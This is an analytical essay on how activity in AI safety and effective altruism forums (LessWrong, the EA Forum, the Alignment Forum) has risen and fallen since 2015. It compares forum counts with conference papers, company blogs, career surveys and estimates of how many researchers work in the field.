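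Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems appeared at the end of March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks earlier, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, had published an open letter a week earlier asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The user who analysed the EA Forum's 2023 posts thought GPT-4 and the letter had probably made AI safety the Forum's leading topic from March onwards, and didn't mention the article. Lightcone credited the article for a rise in the same few weeks, and didn't mention GPT-4 or the letter. Either explanation could be right.

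Daily counts of visits or new accounts on LessWrong might show separate jumps on 14, 22 and 29 March. They would also help because the post counts may miss some newcomers. LessWrong's moderators tightened their standards for new users on 4 April, less than a week after the *TIME* article, so if its readers arrived and wrote weak first posts, many of those posts would never have been counted.

### The FTX effect

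FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known donor in effective altruism, and the EA Forum was the main place where people argued about the collapse. Other scandals followed over the next three months, including an old racist email by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and reports of sexual harassment in the movement. Cheng calls this period the "FTX bump".

The collapse at first brought people to the Forum to argue, but later it seems to have driven people away or given them less reason to come. The end of those arguments can explain the fall in early 2023, since comments settled by about May, but not a decline that lasted through 2024.

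One EA Forum user collected many public measures of effective altruism, including donations and newsletter subscriptions, and found a broad decline after FTX collapsed. Others suggested different causes, such as the price of Bitcoin, which had fallen by about two-thirds in the year before the collapse and could have reduced donations. The user replied that Bitcoin's fall couldn't also explain the drop in Forum engagement, and that a single cause was more likely to affect so many measures at once. Reduced outreach was harder to rule out, though the user thought it explained the drop in newsletter subscriptions better than the drop in Forum use.

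CEA's own figures support the idea of a common cause. Engagement with most of its programmes fell moderately in 2023 and 2024, so the Forum's decline wasn't just due to its layout or software. But less advertising by CEA could also explain the fall across its programmes.

LessWrong is a partial comparison because it was exposed to the same AI news but had much weaker ties to FTX. Its figures peaked in 2023 while the EA Forum's were falling, as expected if the FTX collapse hurt the EA Forum in particular. Lightcone Infrastructure's impression was that LessWrong also lost some activity because of the collapse, though much less than the EA Forum or 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism careers-advice organisation. Many people write on both forums, so whatever discouraged them on one could also reduce their writing on the other.

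The decline's end date is also uncertain. CEA's *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025) put it in January 2025, but a reader replied that daily engagement hours had already been steady since mid-October. That month, Cheng became the Forum's interim lead and began shifting its work from software towards finding good writers. The hours are equally consistent with this shift having helped and with everyone who was going to leave over FTX having already left.

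### Why quarrels raise comments more than posts

A scandal can draw hundreds of comments on a handful of posts. People need a lot to say to write a post, and most of the obvious posts appear within a few days, but readers can keep commenting as long as they disagree with each other. Most readers can also form an opinion on whether an organisation behaved badly, whereas far fewer can comment on a new interpretability method.

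Activity on the EA Forum in 2023 rose around particular events. Comments had fallen further than posts, but they picked up in September and October, when users were arguing about how Nonlinear, a small effective altruism organisation, had treated former employees, and in December, when Nonlinear published its reply. Posts rose in the spring because of April Fools' Day.

Three of the ten topics with the most comments were criticism of effective altruism's work, culture or organisations, but none of the three was among the ten topics with the most posts. Among topics with at least 20 posts, all three were in the top five by average karma, while the tag for large language models was among the lowest. An analyst who counted only high-karma posts would keep most of the criticism but could miss some of the writing about AI.

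If drama drives engagement, as Cheng wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum*, a rise in comments during a scandal may be an early sign of people leaving. The comment count falls in calm years, which can look like declining interest in AI safety and every other subject on the site, even those the scandal didn't involve.

However, the analyst matched the 2023 bursts to events only afterwards, which weakens the explanations, and found no clear cause for the summer bursts. Something is always happening on the forum, so people can find a likely event for most peaks. A better test would list the large events first, from a source such as newspaper archives, and then count how many produced a burst.

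### AI 2027 and the growth of 2025

AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and its website had over nine million views by December. Lightcone Infrastructure credits the scenario with a lot of discussion on LessWrong about when powerful AI will arrive, but doesn't say how much of LessWrong's extra traffic that year came from AI 2027. People could read the scenario without visiting LessWrong.

In the same year, research on emergent misalignment also started long discussions. Lightcone helped promote MIRI's book about AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which came out in September and became a *New York Times* bestseller. Inkhaven filled November with daily posts, and chatbot referrals and AI agents added visits all year. An annual total combines all of these, but monthly figures would at least separate April from September and November.

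AI safety was the EA Forum's most common topic in 2023, so the forum should have grown in 2025 if public interest in AI were enough to increase activity on any forum that discussed it. The number of people logging in rose by only 1%. Unlike LessWrong's figures, however, that number leaves out most passing visitors and bots, because they never log in. CEA also reported 30% more visitors who viewed at least three pages on effectivealtruism.org, the movement's introductory website, which CEA was working to promote. Some of the gap between the forums may therefore reflect the difference between casual visits, which rose, and regular use, which barely did.

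CEA's other programmes also grew. The number of people who clicked a link in its newsletter rose by 18%, and attendance at its virtual events more than doubled. The movement could therefore grow while EA Forum activity stayed flat, partly because CEA had moved staff from the Forum to those programmes.

### How much of a rise lasts

The *retained share* of a rise measures how much of it remains once the news has passed:

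retained share = (later level − earlier level) ÷ (peak − earlier level)

The table gives three invented forums that all jump from 200 AI safety posts a month to 500.

| Invented example | Earlier level | Peak | A year later | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News forum | 200 | 500 | 215 | 5% |
| Recruiting forum | 200 | 500 | 380 | 60% |
| Quarrelling forum | 200 | 500 | 140 | −20% |

The news forum's activity is almost back to its starting level. The recruiting forum has kept 180 of its 300 extra posts a month, so either newcomers have stayed or its old members are writing more. The quarrelling forum is less active than before the event, so its retained share is negative.

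The share of a rise in posts that appears to last depends on the length of the counting period. Suppose a forum normally has 50 posts a week, jumps to 170 in the week of an announcement, and then has 70, 60 and 50 in the next three weeks. A year later it has 65 a week. Weekly counts rise by 120 at the peak and are 15 above the earlier level a year later, so 12.5% of the rise remains. Four-week counts go from 200 to 350 and are 260 a year later, so 60 of the 150-post rise, or 40%, remains. Longer periods make a rise look more lasting because they average the peak with quieter weeks.

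Growth that was already under way also inflates the result. At 2% a month, a forum with 200 posts would reach about 254 within a year without any event. If the recruiting forum had been growing at that rate, only 126 of its 380 posts a year later would be above that trend, and its retained share would fall from 60% to 42%.

The 2023 EA Forum chart isn't enough to calculate the retained share of the FTX rise. The formula needs the activity level from before November 2022, but the chart starts in January, when the arguments were already under way, and its starting value of 1.0 is close to the peak. A new download of the posts and comments would provide the earlier level.

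The earlier level is harder to choose for LessWrong because AI posts were already well above their level at the start of 2022 when ChatGPT arrived. Autumn 2022 would be the right baseline for ChatGPT's effect alone, while early 2022 would also capture the effect of that spring's essays and models. The later level should probably come from 2024, before AI 2027 and Inkhaven. Even then, stricter moderation had been removing newcomers' posts since April 2023, so counting published posts would understate how much of the rise lasted. The number of people submitting each month, including those whose posts were rejected, would be a better measure of how many stayed.

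## Research and discussion that take place elsewhere

When a forum's activity falls after a burst of news, some of the people who stopped posting have lost interest, but others may be writing elsewhere. Forum counts can leave out work for two reasons. The first is *displacement*, in which people who used to post on the forums now publish or talk elsewhere, so a forum's count can fall while the field stays the same size. The second is *dilution*, in which new people enter the field and never join the forums, so the count can stay level while the field grows.

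### Papers

ArXiv is a public website where researchers post preprints. Every paper has a date, an abstract and a list of authors, but an analyst counting AI safety papers still has to choose search terms. According to *Methodology*, the notes to a 2025 review of technical AI safety research, the reviewers collected every paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, plus all papers by about 120 safety researchers. Their search for "alignment" also returned papers on sequence indexing, which they had to filter out.

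Conference papers are public too, but some alignment researchers avoid conferences. One who wanted a specialist journal explained why on LessWrong: a review within four months counted as fast, few reviewers knew the subject, and many alignment researchers had never learned to write the kind of paper that machine learning conferences accept. The field now has a journal, Alignment Journal, with philanthropic funding and an advisory board that includes Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. It has begun inviting some authors to submit. This will lower the Alignment Forum's count only if they send the journal work they would once have put on the forum, without also posting it there.

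A paper reaches the forums when someone posts a link to it. LessWrong's lists of posts show the outside site in brackets, so an analyst can count linkposts by where they lead. Those on LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding* page lead to arXiv, the journal *First Monday*, Substack newsletters and personal websites, among others. This count misses posts whose author pasted in the text without entering the link. The response to a linkpost also doesn't show how much the paper matters. For example, a survey of the whole AI alignment field, linked in November 2023, got 22 karma and one comment.

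Research can also move from papers to forums. Riedel and Deibel's database of safety research covers about 360 formal works published from 2016 to 2020 by safety-focused organisations. The number of technical works dropped in 2020, including at DeepMind and OpenAI, but the number of works on strategy and governance did not. Possible causes included a switch to blog posts, the pandemic and papers that organisations hadn't yet listed, but Riedel and Deibel found no strong evidence for any of them. Their yearly counts leave out blog posts, so they can't show whether the missing work went to the Alignment Forum, which was then two years old. If it did, part of the forum's activity in 2020 was research that would otherwise have appeared in papers.

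### Company research blogs

AI companies publish some safety research only on their own sites. OpenAI's *Hello World*, which opened the company's alignment blog in December 2025, describes the blog as a place for ideas "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper", including work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. In the LessWrong post *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, an OpenAI researcher explained that the blog was needed because the company had more safety research than they had expected, much of it too short or informal for the main company blog, and because "most OpenAI researchers aren't on LessWrong".

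That remark is the most direct testimony for dilution, though some of those researchers may have used LessWrong in the past. It also suggests that the new blog took little from the forums. The blog mostly made public some work that couldn't be counted before, so the forums' share of published research would fall even if they lost no posts.

In the same discussion, a Google DeepMind researcher wrote that the team there, by contrast, mostly posts informal work straight to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, because a separate site helps the company's reputation more than it helps readers. For at least one paper, the team planned two posts, one on LessWrong for specialists and one on its own blog for machine learning researchers with some interest in safety. LessWrong's data therefore include much of DeepMind's informal research and probably little of OpenAI's, so comparing the two companies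 by forum posts would mostly reflect their publishing habits.

The gap may have narrowed since. According to *Announcing*, the researcher promised to crosspost OpenAI's blog after a reader asked. If OpenAI kept the promise, LessWrong gained posts without any increase in research. Counting the blog's own posts requires the same sorting as LessWrong's AI tag, since OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* lists technical work on safety evaluations next to "An Alien Mind", a reflection by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that calls for international coordination.

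Forum users also share company work. *OpenAI's Alignment Plans* (dkirmani, 2022), posted in August 2022, linked to a statement on OpenAI's site and got 60 karma and 17 comments. LessWrong lists dkirmani as the author, so a count of authors credits the person who shared the statement, not whoever wrote it. One commenter asked about inner alignment, the problem of whether a model adopts the goal its developers train it for. An OpenAI employee replied with a link to a Substack essay by Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company. The forum's records include the question and the reply, but not the essay.

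Forum posts can therefore be a misleading measure of how much work is being done on a research topic. In July 2023 a reader of the Alignment Forum wrote that interest in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, seemed to have waned outside OpenAI over the previous three years. The reader was going by posts on the forum and people's public descriptions of their work. An OpenAI researcher replied that people at DeepMind and Anthropic had been running preliminary experiments on debate, and that most people working on it didn't post much on the forums.

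*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 technical safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest category, with 31 papers, was better ways of using human feedback, which includes debate but doesn't count it separately. The total covers only papers on the companies' websites and arXiv papers whose first author worked at one of the three companies, so it misses research they kept private or released in some other form. Companies may hold research back to protect a commercial advantage, for security, or because nobody wants to write the paper.

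### Newsletters

Substack is a service for publishing essays online and emailing them to subscribers. An analyst can count the public essays, but usually can't see how many people read them. Many of the essays also appear on LessWrong. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, for example, appeared both on LessWrong and in the newsletter of Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI. LessWrong's post count includes the essay, but its comment and visitor figures leave out people who read it only in the newsletter.

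If a newsletter writer stopped copying essays to LessWrong, the site would have fewer new posts even though the writer was publishing as much as before. Writers who dislike LessWrong's rules on LLM text have another reason to stop. These cases would be easy to find, because the newsletter's archive would continue after the LessWrong copies stopped.

One LessWrong user complained that AI safety researchers had to subscribe separately to an arXiv reader, Google's AI blog and the personal blogs of academics such as Yoshua Bengio. The user wanted LessWrong to employ part-time staff to link everything relevant on the forums. This would make the site a better index of the field, but the number of posts would jump even if the amount of research stayed the same.

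LessWrong has also gained activity that moved there from elsewhere. In *Meta: IAFF vs LessWrong*, a researcher complained that alignment posts had become almost impossible to follow since their authors moved from the Agent Foundations Forum to LessWrong, where the posts were mixed with everything else. The researcher asked for a way to see only the alignment posts, or for authors to keep posting links on the old forum.

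### Slack, Discord and conversation

Some discussion takes place in group chats on Slack and Discord, many of which admit only people whom an organiser has approved. To join one Slack workspace, for people who work on the alignment community itself, newcomers must message the organiser and describe what they do. Volunteers keep lists of AI safety communities, so outsiders can count such groups, but only members can see the messages. The 2025 review left out Discord servers and "underground gdoc samizdat" (private Google Docs that researchers pass around), and the reviewers admitted that they mostly miss early-stage work.

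In mid-2024 an EA Forum user wrote that the site felt quiet on the subjects they cared about, and thought important threads were "now happening in private slack / in-person conversations or just not happening". If some weren't happening at all, the Forum's decline was partly a real loss of activity. Other users suggested more ordinary explanations, such as summer holidays. One commenter preferred to discuss anything they were thinking hard about in person or by email rather than on the Forum, which they used to build a reputation, share finished reports and see what other people were doing.

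Some commenters had given up on the Forum because few people responded to technical writing. A biosecurity researcher hadn't posted some technical notes there because so few readers would care about them. Only four people had voted on the researcher's careful comment about detecting new diseases, while less important comments on a community controversy had about ten times the karma. Another user, new to AI governance, had shared a team's research, was disappointed by the response, and said they would put the effort into other parts of the project next time.

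This testimony is about the EA Forum, and mostly about strategy, policy and biosecurity. The user who started the discussion assumed that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were handling technical alignment well. The same user believed that a lot of AI policy work was going on without a common public forum, partly because many people in policy don't want to be closely associated with effective altruism. People who never posted for that reason are a case of dilution.

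Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, has encouraged people to meet in person. When it interviewed users around 2021, many said their main difficulties were finding collaborators and getting detailed feedback, which new website features could hardly fix. Lightcone opened an office in downtown Berkeley and later a conference campus. Conversations there don't show up in LessWrong's data unless someone writes them up, and then the posts may all arrive at once, as when people at a MIRI summer programme filled the new Alignment Forum with posts in a day.

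Event organisers usually publish dates and speakers, and some publish recordings. In *AI in 2025* (2025), FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, promised recordings and materials from the on-the-record sessions of a policy conference. Analysts can use such records to count events, but not to recover what people discussed off the record.

### What LessWrong publishes that nobody else does

A count of papers alone would also miss a lot if Habryka is right that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. The only direct support for this in his 2024 appeal is Paul Christiano's essay and Rob Bensinger's remark. The appeal also lists 14 influential posts with praise from researchers, which give a slightly better idea of what the claim covers.

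At least three of the 14 posts explain other people's ideas. Alex Zhu answered common questions about Christiano's research agenda, Rafael Harth wrote a beginner's guide to inner alignment, and Mark Xu set out an argument of Christiano's about the Solomonoff prior, an idealised rule for making predictions. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, called Zhu's post a major reason he came to work on Christiano's agenda. Whether these posts support Habryka's claim depends on whether an explanation counts as research. A fourth post, "Risks from Learned Optimization", also exists as a paper.

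None of the 14 posts is from after December 2022. A gap of a year would be natural, since praise takes time to accumulate, but the list is not evidence about 2023 or 2024. Habryka was also choosing the site's best work for a fundraiser. A fairer test would be to pick a few hundred alignment posts at random and search for each one on arXiv, company sites and the authors' own blogs. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The claim is most plausible for theory, which Kirchner and colleagues found mainly on the Alignment Forum, and for informal results like DeepMind's. It is less plausible for large experiments, which usually come with a paper.

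Habryka's claim could also stay true while the forums became less important. Suppose 60 of LessWrong's 100 best alignment posts in a year appear nowhere else. Those 60 would be 20% of the field's work of that quality if it produced 300 such pieces that year, and 5% if it produced 1,200.

### Telling displacement from dilution

Suppose the field starts with 100 authors who write 400 pieces a year and post 60% of those pieces on the forums. The table shows two ways the forums' share could halve.

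| Invented example | Pieces by early authors | On forums | Pieces by newcomers | On forums | Forum share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 400 | 240 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| After displacement | 400 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| After dilution | 400 | 240 | 400 | 0 | 30% |

A fall in the forums' share to 30% could result from displacement, in which the forum count drops by half although the field hasn't shrunk, or from dilution, in which the count stays at 240 although the field has doubled.

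An analyst can correct for displacement by searching elsewhere for work by people who used to post. In the example, this search would find all 280 missing pieces. After dilution, it would find only 160 of the 560 missing pieces, because the newcomers never posted on the forums. To correct for dilution, the analyst would need a list of researchers from another source, such as company staff pages or conference papers, and would have to work out what fraction of their output reaches the forums.

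An analyst could measure displacement by following a fixed group of early authors, such as everyone who wrote at least three posts on the Alignment Forum by the end of 2019, about 14 months after its launch. The minimum of three would exclude people who posted once during a workshop. For each later year, the analyst would count the pieces each person published on the forums, on arXiv, on company blogs and in newsletters. If the group's total output held steady while the forums' share shrank, that would be displacement.

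The analyst would also need to record where people worked, because someone who joins a company and stops publishing would otherwise appear to have left the field. Authors who write under pseudonyms would be hard to match with their papers.

An analyst could measure dilution by checking how many of the 120 or so researchers whose papers the 2025 review collected had ever posted on a forum. The reviewers also collected every Alignment Forum post and every LessWrong post tagged AI, so they may have been more likely to know of researchers who post there. If so, the result would understate dilution.

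No published study seems to have followed such a group or checked such a list. The evidence for displacement and dilution is testimony, mostly from a few people in comment threads. The remark about OpenAI's researchers comes from a single company employee.

The 2025 review could provide a rougher test sooner, since its team published the list of about 3,300 links it had considered. An analyst could compare the share of links to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reviews, and check whether the people who wrote the other linked work had ever posted there. But the 2025 review added a systematic search of arXiv, which would lower the forums' share even if nobody had changed where they published.

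## Forum counts compared with papers, careers and people

Conference papers are the best outside check on forum counts, because reviewers accept or reject them without regard to karma, tags or a moderator's backlog. Career surveys and estimates of the number of researchers are much rougher. Like forum counts, all of these measures depend on how AI safety is defined, and the choice of definition can change a growth rate by a factor of several.

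### Conference papers from 2020 to 2025

The most detailed recent count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which uses the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted for their main programmes between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing, and three ethics and society. Silva and Oduro wanted to know whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that only eight safety papers mention race. Steep growth helps their argument that safety has come to overshadow ethics, so their counting method is worth checking.

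A language model read every title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It was instructed to choose safety or ethics when in doubt, and it classed 3,172 papers as safety. Another model then rated how central safety was to each of these. Removing the papers in which safety was only a side note left 2,182.

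A paper counted as safety research only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems to guard against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. AI companies use much the same definition in their safety frameworks.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
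| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The figure of 126 is the six-year total minus the counts for the other four years. The number of safety papers rose 38-fold from 2020 to 2025. The total number of papers the conferences accepted rose 2.9-fold, so safety's share rose about 13-fold.

Some of this growth probably comes from researchers who changed what they experimented on. Under the pair's rules, a paper about fooling an image classifier counts as reliability, while a paper about fooling a language model counts as safety. Someone who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2024 would enter the safety count without changing their field much. Papers on attacking, defending, evaluating and constraining models grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770). Over the same period, papers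 on agent foundations, the subject of the Alignment Forum's predecessor, went from about six to about eight.

Growth is much slower under a broader definition of safety that includes discrimination and loss of privacy. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same years, and adding them to the safety papers gives a sevenfold rise, from 352 to 2,495. Roytburg and Miller, who classified papers from many of the same conferences, counted work on robustness in general as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's first model classified only 27% the same way.

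The labels seem good enough to show a trend. When a model from a different family repeated the rating step for safety and ethics papers, it agreed with the original in 85% of cases, though much of that agreement could be chance, since most papers pass. Where the two models disagreed, one of them read the abstract and agreed with the original rating in 29 of 34 cases. The larger set of papers from before the rating step grows in the same pattern, so strict or lenient rating didn't cause the increase. But the count leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, so it misses a good deal of the research that the forums discuss.

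### Papers and LessWrong after 2022

LessWrong's activity peaked in 2023 and was lower in 2024 on many measures. The number of safety papers rose 3.6-fold between the same two years, from 160 to 580.

Delay explains part of this mismatch, because Silva and Oduro date a paper by its conference. NeurIPS, the largest of the ten, meets in December and takes submissions in May. ICLR, also large, meets in spring and takes submissions the previous autumn. Researchers had usually finished the papers in the 2024 count between about August 2023 and June 2024, after some months of work. The delay is longer for papers that a conference had already rejected. Many of the 2024 papers therefore came from projects that began during LessWrong's peak year.

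If the delay is a full year, the 580 papers from 2024 count toward 2023, which fits the peak in LessWrong activity. But the 1,282 papers from 2025 would then count toward 2024, so research output would have more than doubled in a year when LessWrong activity fell. The delay would have to be about two years for the two series not to conflict.

Two years is longer than a typical machine learning paper takes, but a newcomer who read about AI risk on LessWrong in 2022 could need that long to change fields and write a first paper. If that explains the lag, the forum was an early sign of the growth in research. ChatGPT could instead have caused the rise in forum activity within days and the rise in conference papers after a year or two, with mostly different people involved. There has been only one such cycle, and yearly totals can't separate these explanations. Matching the names on the 2024 and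 2025 papers against forum accounts would help.

The forums' share of the research has almost certainly fallen. Around 2022, the Alignment Forum carried roughly 400 posts a year, and the ten conferences accepted about 63 safety papers a year. At the same ratio, the 1,282 papers of 2025 would correspond to about 8,100 Alignment Forum posts. Alignment Forum posts also appear on LessWrong, which publishes around 500 posts in an ordinary month, or 6,000 a year, on all subjects. Nobody seems to have published the Alignment Forum's total for 2025, but it can't have kept up. The share seems to have fallen more because newcomers who publish at conferences never join the forums than because regular posters have left.

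### Earlier counts of papers and posts

Paper counts and forum activity had moved in opposite directions once before. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three academic databases for work from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, adjusting their search terms until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant. They found a significant increase in research from 2015. LessWrong's activity, by contrast, kept falling until the site's relaunch in late 2017. Habryka estimates that by 2016 LessWrong had only about a quarter of its peak activity.

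The eleven topics include ethics, privacy and fairness, and research on explaining what AI systems do contributed most to the growth. There were far fewer papers on topics closer to the worries of LessWrong's users, such as interruptibility (whether people can safely switch a system off) and reward hacking (when a system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend). So the rise in academic papers from 2015 to 2019 was mostly in work that LessWrong's users weren't doing, and a narrower count might have matched the forum's activity better.

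Juric and colleagues also warned that a considerable amount of interesting research was never published in a peer-reviewed outlet. Some appeared only in blogs and their comments, and MIRI had decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. A count of papers from that period therefore leaves out some research that a forum count would include, and both leave out what MIRI kept private.

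One way around this is to count papers and posts together. Kirchner and colleagues did so in the study described earlier, also known as *Researching Alignment Research* (2022). They combined the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts with 707 preprints, and used LessWrong's other posts only as a baseline. Software then grouped the texts by similarity. They concluded that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were emerging in parallel.

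The combined total is a weak check on forum counts because three-quarters of it is forum posts. It also counts a short post the same as a long paper. Six researchers are credited on more than 60 items each, so a few people's writing habits could move the total. The data end in March 2022, a few weeks before the number of AI posts on LessWrong began to climb.

The study is more useful as a picture of the field just before the surge. Posts and papers were then on a similar scale, and a large part of alignment research was on one forum. This agrees with a 2022 survey by Thibodeau and colleagues, in which about half the respondents regarded the Alignment Forum as their primary platform for sharing research. By 2025, conference papers had far outgrown that scale.

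### Open Philanthropy's surveys of careers

Forums can also help the field grow by persuading people to work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, has twice surveyed people about how they came to do what they do. Between September and November 2020 it surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved in or interested in work on the long-term future, and later published the results on the EA Forum. In 2023 it surveyed about 350 people whose work it considered promising. The 2023 survey asked about a long list of named organisations, writers and programmes, and then asked each person for their top four.

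The table gives the main 2023 results as reported in Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Open Philanthropy rounded the counts to the nearest five. The shares are based on an assumed 350 respondents.

| Named in the top four, 2023 | Respondents | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 36% |
| University groups | 90 | 26% |
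| Effective altruism conferences | 70 | 20% |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 | 17% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 | 13% |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 40 | 11% |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 | 4% |

Much of Yudkowsky's writing is on LessWrong, so the site's full influence is larger than 11%. Some respondents will have named both, so the number who credited LessWrong or Yudkowsky is between 45 and 85 (13% to 24%).

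These shares probably overstate LessWrong's part in the field as a whole. Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite to the 2020 survey, mostly people its staff or their advisers already knew. A researcher who came to safety through a machine learning doctorate, without meeting anyone from effective altruism, would rarely have been invited. Eli Rose, who ran the survey, cautioned in *Introduction & Takeaways* about its small samples and the particular type of person it covered. The 2023 results also suggest strong selection, since 60 people named Open Philanthropy, the funder asking the question. Habryka left it out of his own comparison because he thought its score was an artifact of the survey.

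The two surveys don't show whether LessWrong was bringing in more people in 2023 than in 2020, because the available figures measure different things. The 2023 figures are counts of mentions. For 2020, Lightcone had only Open Philanthropy's estimates of what each organisation spent per point of impact, with respondents weighted by how valuable the funder expected their work to be. The estimates were $46 for LessWrong, $88 for 80,000 Hours, and $223 for CEA with the EA Forum. A cheap website does well on that measure even if it influences few people.

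The surveys do support a causal link from the forum to careers, probably with a long and uneven delay. Lightcone Infrastructure thinks a new LessWrong reader usually needs three or four years, including a lot of time with others in person, to become an active intellectual contributor to the site. By that estimate, people who arrived in the 2023 surge would start to become active contributors in 2026 or 2027. John Wentworth's guess about "Death With Dignity" implies that some people move much faster.

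The number of visitors may also be only weakly related to the number of AI safety careers. Habryka expects most of LessWrong's impact to come from a very small number of important decision-makers who learn something there. If he is right, the site's traffic could halve or double with little change in its influence.

### Estimates of the number of people

Stephen McAleese estimated that in 2025 the equivalent of about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical research and 500 on other work such as governance. When the Alignment Forum opened in 2018, its team thought 50 to 100 people worked in the field. If the two estimates cover roughly the same kind of researcher, the number of technical researchers grew 6- to 12-fold in seven years.

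LessWrong's activity grew four- to fivefold from 2017, a very low year, to 2024. This is closer to the growth in people than the 38-fold rise in the conference count over five years is. But all these figures are sensitive to their starting points, and the 2018 estimate was only a rough guess by people about to launch a forum for the field.

McAleese's estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper count. If each of the 600 technical researchers helped write two accepted conference papers in 2025, and each paper had five authors, together they would account for 240 papers, less than a fifth of the 1,282. Most of the other papers must come from academics and students outside his estimate, who may work on safety part-time or may not think of themselves as safety researchers. The size of the field in 2025 therefore depends heavily on whether it includes these people, who are also the least likely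 to post on LessWrong.

Comment counts also don't always track the number of people. In 2018, a reader was puzzled that alignment posts drew so few comments compared with the old posts on decision theory (the study of how to choose between actions), and remembered when LessWrong had hundreds of comments a day. A member of the LessWrong team replied that users' habits had changed a lot since then.

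The reader gave no count of comments or researchers, but specialisation could explain the pattern. Almost any regular user could argue about a decision theory puzzle, while only a handful of readers may be able to reply usefully to a technical post on alignment.

CEA's programmes give a rough measure of interest in effective altruism, which overlaps with AI safety but also covers global health and animal welfare. They shrank in 2023 and 2024, then grew by about 25% in 2025, according to a commenter on CEA's report for that year, while the EA Forum stayed flat. The commenter said the rise would be less impressive if annual swings of 10% to 20% were normal, and asked for figures from earlier years. CEA's newsletter also lost subscribers in 2023 and 2024 and gained them in 2025, reaching nearly 64,000 early in 2026.

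### Periods of agreement and disagreement

The surveys of careers are missing from the table because they give no trend.

| Period | Forum counts | Papers | People | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | LessWrong falls to its low point | Rise in Juric and colleagues' broad count | No estimate | Forums and papers part |
| 2018–2021 | LessWrong and the EA Forum grow; the Alignment Forum opens | Rise in Kirchner and colleagues' combined count; 34 safety papers at conferences in 2020 | 50 to 100 researchers in 2018 | Same direction, but the combined count is mostly forum posts |
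| 2022–2023 | AI posts on LessWrong climb and activity peaks in 2023; the EA Forum falls after FTX | 126 conference papers in 2021 and 2022 together, then 160 in 2023 | CEA's programmes shrink in 2023 | Papers rise with LessWrong; the EA Forum falls with CEA's programmes |
| 2023–2024 | Both forums fall | 160 conference papers become 580 | CEA's programmes shrink again | Both forums part from papers; the EA Forum still matches CEA's programmes |
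| 2024–2025 | LessWrong's recorded sessions and page views rise by about 65%, or about a third after a correction for AI agents; the EA Forum is flat | 580 conference papers become 1,282 | About 1,100 people in AI safety in 2025; CEA's programmes grow by about 25% | LessWrong rises with papers, though more slowly; the EA Forum parts from both measures |
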